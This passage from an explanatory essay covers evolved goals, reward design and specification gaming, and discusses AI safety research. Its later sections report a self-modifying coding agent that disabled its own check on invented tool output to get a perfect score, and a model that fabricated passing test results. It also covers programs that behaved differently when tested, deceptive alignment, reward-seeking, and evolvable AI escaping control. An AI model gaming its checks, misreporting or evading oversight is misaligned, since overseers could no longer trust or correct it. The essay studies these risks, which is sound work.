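The more varied policies were, on average, about as good at their own goals as those from the other methods. But the Planner's instructions were to explore more boldly whenever this diversity score was low, so the score partly measures how well the Planner followed them. The researchers also point out that each method's score depends on the rewards it generated, which makes the three columns hard to compare.

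### Are the evolved goals useful for anything else?

A better comparison used ten card tasks the researchers had fixed before evolution began, such as playing cards in ascending order or reaching a target sum. For each method, they randomly drew 15 policies from the final survivors and froze them. A new policy then learned which of the 15 should act at each step, and competed against a policy trained from scratch on the same task for 20,000 episodes.

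After 10,000 episodes, the new policy beat its opponent in 62% of comparisons when it used the *Habitats* policies, counting a tie as half a win. The figure was 53% without the Planner, a difference of less than one task in ten, and 47% without parents. On five tasks, the *Habitats* version and its opponent both averaged exactly 10 points.

The test doesn't establish that the evolved policies halve the training needed, because the researchers did not report how well a policy trained from scratch performs after 10,000 episodes. Even if the evolved policies do save 10,000 episodes per task, training all 15 took 300,000 episodes, so they would have to be used on 30 tasks to make up for that. The test tasks were also similar to goals that had already evolved. One required a card of one value between two matching cards of another, the same goal as an evolved reward called The Symmetric Sandwich.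 The policies were useful for these tasks, but the experiment did not test them on unfamiliar kinds of task.

### One generalist replaces four specialists

In one run on the card table, a policy trained on a reward called The Composite Arithmetic Solver displaced four specialists. Their goals were to put cards in ascending order, space their values evenly, make a consecutive sequence and find numbers that divide one another. The solver's reward combined multiplication with evenly spaced sequences. This probably explains much of its success, since a sequence such as 3, 4, 5 is also sorted and consecutive.

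The survival rule removed the four rewards because another policy was better at earning them. The population could still earn those rewards, but it had fewer distinct goals. The language models then restored the variety by writing new goals, including sandwiches of prime numbers and descending sequences in which each card divides the one before. A similar takeover and recovery happened in a second run, but not in the third.

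Engineers often want a generalist, but under this rule its success reduces the number of goals. Variety then depends on how fast the language models can generate goals that the generalist has not already mastered.

### A reward that changes with its learner

A single goal can also need a changing reward. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes training language models for creative writing and role play, which it calls open-ended because they have no correct answer to check, not because they produce endless novelty. During training, a model may learn to exploit a scoring system that worked well at first, or its answers may all begin to get nearly the same score.

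EvoRS evolves the whole scoring system: the criteria, how each one is scored and how the results are combined. For example, it can add a checklist alongside the main graded score, or a penalty for a specific fault. Every five training steps, a language model examines recent responses and their scores, identifies a problem and proposes several revisions. EvoRS then rescores the same responses under each revision and adopts one only if it corrects the problem, leaves sensible scores intact and still distinguishes good answers from bad ones.

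In one update, 25 steps into training on writing, the language model found placeholders, unsupported details and visible word counts in the responses. It made three of the six criteria stricter, and EvoRS checked the change on 48 responses to 12 prompts.

The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter model after 120 training steps. Quality is the average score from three language model judges, and the hacking rate is the share of responses that contain known tricks for gaming a reward.

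| Reward system | Writing quality | Role-play quality | Hacking rate, writing | Hacking rate, role play |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No training | 54.9 | 60.9 | 7.7% | 6.1% |
| Fixed criteria | 56.3 | 59.9 | 13.8% | 7.4% |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 65.7 | 6.5% | 5.3% |
| Final EvoRS system, used throughout | 56.3 | 60.6 | – | – |

Using the final scoring system from the start worked much less well than letting it evolve, so part of the benefit must have come from having the right reward at each stage. The capture-the-flag agents similarly needed different rewards early and late in training. But EvoRS kept improving the measure of a fixed goal that people had chosen, which was good writing and convincing role play as judged by language models.

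### How open-ended are the goals?

*Habitats* produces new goals, but its main runs lasted only 15 generations on the card table and 6 elsewhere. The researchers extended these to 30 and 10. On the card table, diversity levelled off at about 0.6. This figure doesn't show whether the process was open-ended, because it only measures differences between policies within one generation. A population that cycled endlessly through the same goals could be just as diverse by this measure.

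Hughes and colleagues' definition requires later goals to keep getting harder to predict for someone who has seen the earlier ones. *Habitats* didn't measure this, but its card goals suggest that the difficulty would soon stop increasing. The early goals include ascending order, a peak in the middle and a sandwich, and many later ones apply these patterns to odd, even, prime or composite numbers. An observer who has seen a few dozen could probably guess how new goals are formed, even if thousands of combinations remained untried.

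New policies in *Habitats* also start from scratch, because only the reward code passes to the next generation. In POET, a walker could take what it had learned on one course to a harder one, but every goal in *Habitats* must be simple enough to learn in a single training run. The goals can become more elaborate, but the population can't build up to one that takes a long series of skills.

Much of the variety comes from the language models. The paper's main example is a Cheetah that learned to gallop backwards. The environment description given to the models had already listed running backwards as an example of an interesting goal, though the paper describes such behaviours as emerging without a target. Other goals were less obvious, such as moving the cart at a steady speed with the pole hanging straight down. When the researchers used a stronger language model on the card table, final diversity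 rose from about 0.49 to 0.80, which also suggests that the supply of goals depends on what the model can generate.

Hughes and colleagues argue that a model trained on a fixed collection of data cannot be open-ended to an observer who has learned to predict that data. But they accept that a model can recombine ideas in new ways if something outside it tests the results, so a larger system that includes the model might still produce new goals. Language models have found mathematical results that nobody had written down. In *Habitats*, the trained policies provide an outside test, but only of whether a goal can be learned and differs from the others. The language model judges whether the goal is worth pursuing, and *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that models choose differently from people when they set their own learning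 goals.

*Habitats* states that its bounded environments and short runs rule out any claim of unbounded evolution. A richer world and longer runs might take evolution much further, as a richer set of courses did for POET, but nobody has yet shown that new goals would keep appearing.

### Many goals, but not one agent's own

Even an endless supply of goals would not give any single agent motivations of its own. The population in *Habitats* has many goals, but each policy has only one, which it cannot question, exchange or add to. The backward runner, for example, did not choose running backwards over jumping. In the reuse test, the researchers used the policies as tools for whatever task they had set.

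*Habitats* lacks an agent that holds several motives at once, weighs them against one another and forms new goals from them as its situation changes. Kanagawa and Doya's prey were a little closer to this, even with their short list of rewards, because a single animal could want food, fear predators and have to learn to balance the two. It matters less that the goals in *Habitats* came from a language model, since people also take up goals that somebody else suggested and may come to care about them deeply.

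Researchers have also built agents that generate, choose and practise their own goals. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) notes that in one such system, based on a language model, the designers had added goal-setting as a separate stage. The paper also puts language-model agents in a world that did not exist during their training, to see whether they invent tasks, experiment and play without being prompted. Such behaviour would be better evidence of an agent's own motivation than a long list of assigned goals. But language models are trained on a great deal of text about people who explore and play, so the agents might be imitating them.

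## Do evolved agents pursue what they were selected for?

If selection did give an agent lasting motivations, they could still differ from what its designer intended, for two reasons. The fitness function may not measure what the designer meant. Even if it does, selection may produce an agent that wants something else that happened to correlate with high fitness.

Suppose an engineer evolves the four-legged robot to carry parcels across a warehouse and scores it by distance. If the robot somersaults across the floor and crushes the parcels, the fitness function was wrong. Suppose instead that the engineer scores undamaged parcels delivered, and the robot walks well but has inherited a reward for seeing scenery move past its camera. Nothing else moved in the simulator, so the robot could earn that reward only by walking. In a real warehouse, it may stop beside a conveyor belt and watch the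 belt move. No change to the score would have prevented this, because in the simulator a robot that sought moving scenery delivered as many parcels as one that sought to deliver parcels.

### High scores by unintended means

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018; journal version 2020) collects 32 first-hand accounts of evolving programs that surprised the researchers running them. It suggests that the most common surprise is a fitness function that selects for something its author did not intend. The organisers picked the best stories from 90 submissions, so the collection can't show how often this happens. But researchers usually fix such faults and leave them out of their papers, so published results probably make them look rarer than they are.

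In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, whose bodies and controllers could both mutate. A creature's fitness was its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for legs or a snake-like motion, but the creatures evolved tall, rigid bodies and fell over, some of them adding a somersault to get farther. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

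GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving them. In one experiment, a program's fitness depended on how closely its output matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs got perfect scores at once, although they were still broken. One program had deleted the files containing the correct output. With nothing left to compare against, the test gave every program full marks.

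In the third case, Charles Ofria of Michigan State University was studying how self-copying programs cope with high mutation rates. To keep the programs from also evolving to copy themselves faster, Ofria tested every new mutant in an isolated environment and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The copying rate stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. The isolated environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria then varied the inputs to match the normal environment. After that, the programs performed the tasks that sped up their copying at random, only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the normal environment and deleting any program that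 copied itself faster than its ancestors.

The test deleted every fast mutant that behaved the same way in both environments, so the only fast mutants left were those that behaved differently. The programs did not need to understand that they were being tested for this to happen. A safety test that decides which candidates reproduce could likewise select for candidates that pass it without being safe.

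### Why judging outcomes leaves the means open

Selection favours neither of two candidates with the same score, however they got it. Which kind the search finds first depends mainly on how common each is among the genomes that mutation can reach. If one random body in 1,000 falls two metres and one in 10 million walks two metres, the search will find about 10,000 fallers for every walker. Lehman and colleagues write that exploiting a loophole is often functionally simpler than achieving the outcome the experimenter wanted.

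People also leave out of a fitness function whatever they take for granted. One evolved lens system in the collection beat earlier designs by a factor of two, but it included a lens more than 20 metres thick, which nobody had thought to exclude. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, describes a robot that reaches its destination but knocks over a vase on the way. Here the fitness function describes the goal correctly but leaves out everything else. A designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but not for every object that a robot might damage in an office.

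Step-by-step rewards can limit the means more closely, though they also have loopholes, as the circling bicycle showed. But people often want evolution to be free to reach a goal by any means. When AlphaEvolve searched for a way to multiply matrices, any method was acceptable, however strange, if it gave the right product with fewer multiplications. Judging only outcomes works well when the evaluator can check everything people care about, but it works badly for a household robot or a business strategy, where people care a lot about how the result is achieved.

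The usual remedy is to watch what evolves, fix the fitness function and run the search again. In a simulator, this takes time and computation. Lehman points out that it is much less acceptable when candidates act in the real world, where even the first version of a fitness function could cause harm.

### A self-improving agent games its score

A more recent case comes from *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used the coding agent of that name, which rewrites its own program, to correct a fault in the language model it ran on. In long sessions, the model sometimes wrote fake output from software tools it had not run, including reports that all tests had passed. The researchers scored each version of the agent from 0 to 2 for how well it avoided this, and let the system produce 150 versions.

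One version got a perfect score without solving the problem, after only two modifications in its line of descent. It changed its own records so that the check for invented tool use no longer worked, although its instructions told it to leave that part of the records alone. Another version scored 1.67 legitimately, for example by removing invented output from the text, so deploying the highest scorer would have meant deploying the version that had disabled the check.

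It is unclear whether the language model meant to defeat the check. In its code comments, the model described the change as a tidier way of keeping records, so the effect on the score may have been an accident. Selection would favour the change either way. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agent while it modified itself. This did not prevent the failure, but they report that this kind of gaming was more frequent when the code was not hidden. They found the cause by reading the changes in the agent's line of descent, which is easier with a program than with a neural network's weights.

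Qiu and colleagues saw less reward hacking with an evolution strategy, but that strategy would probably not prevent this kind, because a disabled check stays disabled for all neighbouring candidates.

### When the fitness function is right

An agent can also score well on a sound measure by following a different cue from the one the measure was meant to test. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved neural networks that had to learn, within their lifetime, which objects were food and which were poison. The edibility of each object changed at random every generation, so the networks could not inherit the answers. Some of the best networks ignored most of what they sensed. Food and poison always alternated in the experiment, and these networks did the opposite of whatever had last brought them a reward. Their choices were correct as long as the order held, but the strategy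 stopped working once the researchers shuffled the objects.

The best-known argument that something similar happens to motivations comes from human evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, and produced people who want food, sex, status, friendship and the welfare of their own children. In the past, these desires usually led to descendants. Now people use contraception to have sex without having children, and hardly any men try to donate to as many sperm banks as possible, although doing so would spread their genes.

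The Price equation explains how evolved agents can pursue something other than what they were selected for. Before contraception, a desire for sex covaried with having children, so selection favoured it. A desire for descendants as such would have added little and required a concept our ancestors lacked. Selection also could not act against using contraceptives before they existed.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues used this example in their 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization* to set out a general problem. They call a process that searches for good systems, such as evolution or gradient descent, a base optimiser. If it produces a system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, they call that system a mesa-optimiser. The mesa-optimiser's goal may differ from the measure that the base optimiser used, and inner alignment is their term for making the two match. One reason for a mismatch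 is that the real objective can take too much computation to pursue directly. For example, babies dislike pain, so they don't have to work out how stubbing a toe would affect the spread of their genes.

This agrees with the boxes experiment of Singh and colleagues, where the best reward differed from fitness even though the search had not failed. But if boxes no longer contained food, an agent with that reward would waste part of its life opening them.

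Hubinger and colleagues were also concerned that a system which understands the process selecting it might behave as required during training in order to survive, and pursue its own goal afterwards. Ofria's programs behaved in an outwardly similar way without that understanding, which suggests that selection can produce the behaviour before it produces an agent able to plan it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the human example central to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They add the case of artificial sweeteners. A taste for sugar evolved because sugar supplies energy, and people then invented substances that satisfy the taste but supply no energy. They argue that nobody looking at early humans could have predicted such preferences just from knowing that selection favoured reproduction. They expect a powerful AI's preferences to be just as hard to predict from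 its training, and very unlikely to be compatible with human welfare.

The human case shows that a capable mind can want something quite different from what it was selected for, but one case can't show how large the difference would usually be. Many people still want children, and most parents care a great deal about theirs. If contraception remains available for long enough, selection should also favour a stronger desire for children, but such a slow correction wouldn't help someone who needs an AI to behave well soon.

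### Two replies, and where they apply

Steven Byrnes, a researcher on brain-like AI, objected to the analogy with evolution in a 2021 essay, *Against Evolution as an Analogy for How Humans Will Create AGI*. Evolution was an automatic outer loop that built the brain's learning algorithm, whereas Byrnes expects people to write an AI's learning algorithm themselves. Training the AI would then correspond to a person learning over a lifetime rather than to millions of years of selection. This would not make the AI safe. Byrnes expects that what it comes to want may still differ from its reward function, though the problem would have a different structure from the one in the evolutionary story.

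In two essays from 2023, including *Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn*, Quintin Pope argued that the human case doesn't show what AI training will do. Natural selection shaped the genome, which sets up a brain with innate rewards, and each brain then learns its values from its own experience. People like ice cream because they ate it and found it rewarding, not because they acquired the taste on the savannah. Ancient and modern people are therefore like two learners with the same reward system but different training, whereas the worry about AI concerns a single learner that behaves well in training and then meets something new. Developers can also adjust a model's weights directly in response to what it does, while selection could influence a brain's values only through the genome.

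Both replies are good reasons not to predict the future of language models from human history, but they are much weaker for agents with an inherited reward and an inner loop of learning. Byrnes predicts how people will build AI, and his prediction does not cover cases where engineers do leave the reward or the learning rule to selection, as with the capture-the-flag agents. Pope's reply depends on a difference between ordinary training and human evolution, and in that respect these agents are like humans, because selection chooses their rewards and each agent then learns from them in whatever environment it encounters.

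Experiments show that evolved agents, like humans, can pursue things that don't improve their fitness. The drives that evolved in Metoyer's agents stopped being useful once their world contained a button that satisfied them all. Some of Kanagawa and Doya's agents evolved a liking for poison even though their world had not changed, so drives can fail to match fitness without a new environment.

Agents whose weights evolve directly are different. When an evolution strategy fine-tunes a language model, selection acts on the weights that produce the behaviour, and the model does not inherit a reward to learn from. The human case is therefore hardly more relevant to such a model than to one trained with GRPO. Engineers also always have options that natural selection lacked. If they anticipate the equivalent of contraception, they can include it in the training worlds before the agent is deployed.

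### Which traits spread during reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is itself a kind of selection, so the mathematics of evolution can help predict what it does to a model's traits. Suppose a language model gives answer $i$ to a question with probability $p_i$ and receives the reward $r_i$. Let $R$ be the average reward and $\sigma_R$ its standard deviation. If training makes each answer more or less likely according to how far its reward is from the average, as GRPO roughly does, then

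$$\frac{dp_i}{dt}=\kappa\eta\,p_i\,\frac{r_i-R}{\sigma_R},$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant that sets the speed of learning. Biologists call this a replicator equation. If $z_i$ measures some trait of answer $i$, multiplying by $z_i$ and adding up over all answers gives

$$\frac{d\bar z}{dt}=\kappa\eta\,\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(r,z)}{\sigma_R},$$

which is the selection term of the Price equation again. For example, suppose 10% of the answers flatter the user and earn 0.7 on average, while the rest earn 0.5. The covariance is $0.1\times0.9\times0.2=0.018$, so flattery becomes more common. This happens even if the grader pays no attention to flattery, and the flattering answers are better for some other reason.

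*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrated this with a small artificial policy. The reward depended only on a hidden quality of each action, and the researchers gave the actions a second trait correlated with that quality. The second trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. If no action had the trait initially, it could not spread.

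When the trait is the reward itself, $dR/dt=\kappa\eta\,\sigma_R$, so the average reward rises faster when the answers differ more in quality. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tested this formula on 318 training runs. It fitted the constant on a single run, then predicted how much each component of the reward would improve. The predictions correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains. Training of large models therefore follows the equation fairly well, at least for rewards that developers measure.

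Developers are more concerned about traits that they do not measure, such as a motivation to get a high score by any means. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), written with colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test what have so far been verbal arguments about misaligned traits. One prediction is that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

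To see why, suppose training consists of 10,000 updates. If they all happen in one environment, a habit that works only there benefits from all of them. If they are spread over 100 environments, each local habit benefits from only about 100, but a strategy of working out what the grader rewards and producing it could benefit from all 10,000. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a separate toy model, in which enough variety in training lets reward-seeking dominate by the end even if it is very rare at the start. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety this takes.

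Such an agent would pursue almost exactly what it was selected for, and that could make it more dangerous. A robot that seeks moving scenery goes wrong only where scenery moves for the wrong reason, but an agent that seeks a high score has a motive to exploit every flaw it can find in the scoring. Matching an agent's motivation to its fitness function is therefore desirable only if that function is close to what people want.

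Experiments so far have given conflicting results on whether training has this effect. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a run without safety training. Each version was taught that its grader rewarded one behaviour while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose the behaviour the grader rewarded. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This suggests that reinforcement learning does not always turn a model into a reward-seeker, though one failed replication on a different model does not refute the first result.

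Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of a family of motivations that selection would favour about equally. For example, an agent that wanted a high mark and one that wanted its developers to keep using it might behave identically throughout training. The essay also stresses that it is far from certain any of them will arise.

### Breeders and systems that spread by themselves

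In all these cases, people or their programs decide which candidates survive. A paper published in PNAS on 20 April 2026 examines what could happen if they stopped doing so. Eörs Szathmáry, an evolutionary biologist at the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary, and his co-authors call systems "evolvable AI" if they can undergo Darwinian evolution, which requires copying, variation and selection. They warn that such systems may soon emerge.

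The paper compares people who control the process to breeders. A dog breeder chooses which dogs have puppies, and can choose the gentle ones. The breeder therefore sets $w$, the number of descendants in the Price equation. If AI systems instead competed for computers to run on, $w$ would depend on how well they copied themselves and avoided deletion. Traits that helped with this, including the ability to deceive people, would spread whether or not anyone wanted them. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* reports that the paper describes catastrophe as less likely under breeder-like control, though a system might still escape.

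Such evolution could also be much faster than biological evolution. Bacteria acquire resistance to antibiotics partly by picking up genes from unrelated bacteria, so they don't have to wait for the right mutation. According to Open Forum, the paper argues that a language model could similarly predict which abilities it needs to survive, find code that provides them and add it to itself. The authors think the result might be a major evolutionary transition, a change in what kind of thing evolves, as when single cells joined to form animals and plants.

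*Evolvable AI*, whose abstract is reprinted in The Living Library, proposes restricting replication, treating variants of a model as genetic material, and changing the selection pressures so that deception and loss of control are a disadvantage. Restricting replication seems the most important, because selection cannot happen without copies. But the paper argues from biology and reports no experiment of its own, so it does not establish how close today's systems are to spreading without human help.

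Controlling selection also offers less protection than it might seem. Ofria decided which programs survived, but still bred programs that got past the test. If developers repeatedly discard models they catch being deceptive and build on the rest, they may select for models whose deception is harder to detect, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

### Proposed safeguards

Lehman suggests having people judge the candidates' behaviour instead of using a formula. They would have spotted the problem with Sims's falling creatures at once. But people get tired of breeding robots, so the search would need many judges or a model trained to predict their choices. People can also miss problems when they judge quickly. For example, a cleaning robot could pass a brief look at the room by hiding the mess under a rug.

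Mutation is also risky in the real world, because a small change to a safe controller may produce an unsafe one. Lehman considers several remedies, such as mutations that change behaviour only slightly, a learned model that blocks dangerous actions, and a trusted controller that takes over in unfamiliar situations. Researchers had already tried some of these in reinforcement learning, but Lehman doesn't test any of them on an evolving population. He explains that there was little evidence because most experiments in evolutionary robotics take place in bare worlds with only walls and the objects the task needs, so a robot has nothing to damage. He therefore proposes new test worlds, such as mazes with deep holes or fragile objects.

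One proposal, to use evolution to look for failures, had more evidence behind it. Anh Nguyen and colleagues had used a quality diversity algorithm to find many different images that an image-recognition network confidently misidentified. In 2010 Heather Goldsby and Betty Cheng had used novelty search to look for hidden behaviour in a robot's navigation system and in a car's door locks. Such a search can reveal faults that a designer would not have thought to test for, but it cannot prove that none are left.

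Search without a fixed goal makes all of this harder. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman, 2020) describes a tension between control and creativity. Such a search is meant to produce things that nobody foresaw, so nobody can list in advance which of them to forbid, and tight restrictions would remove much of the reason for running it. The paper mainly sets out research questions and offers no tested solution.

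As safeguards, Zhang and colleagues ran every version of the Darwin Gödel Machine in an isolated environment with a time limit, restricted it to changing its own code, and recorded every modification. They found no sign of harmful or malicious behaviour. The record allowed them to explain the false perfect score, so that safeguard has proved useful at least once. The isolation was tested much less severely, because these agents were only trying to improve at programming tasks. The researchers also suggest adding safety to the score, or giving the system a part that it cannot modify and that can shut down the rest. They did not try either, and a safety score would be another measure that agents could evolve to exploit.
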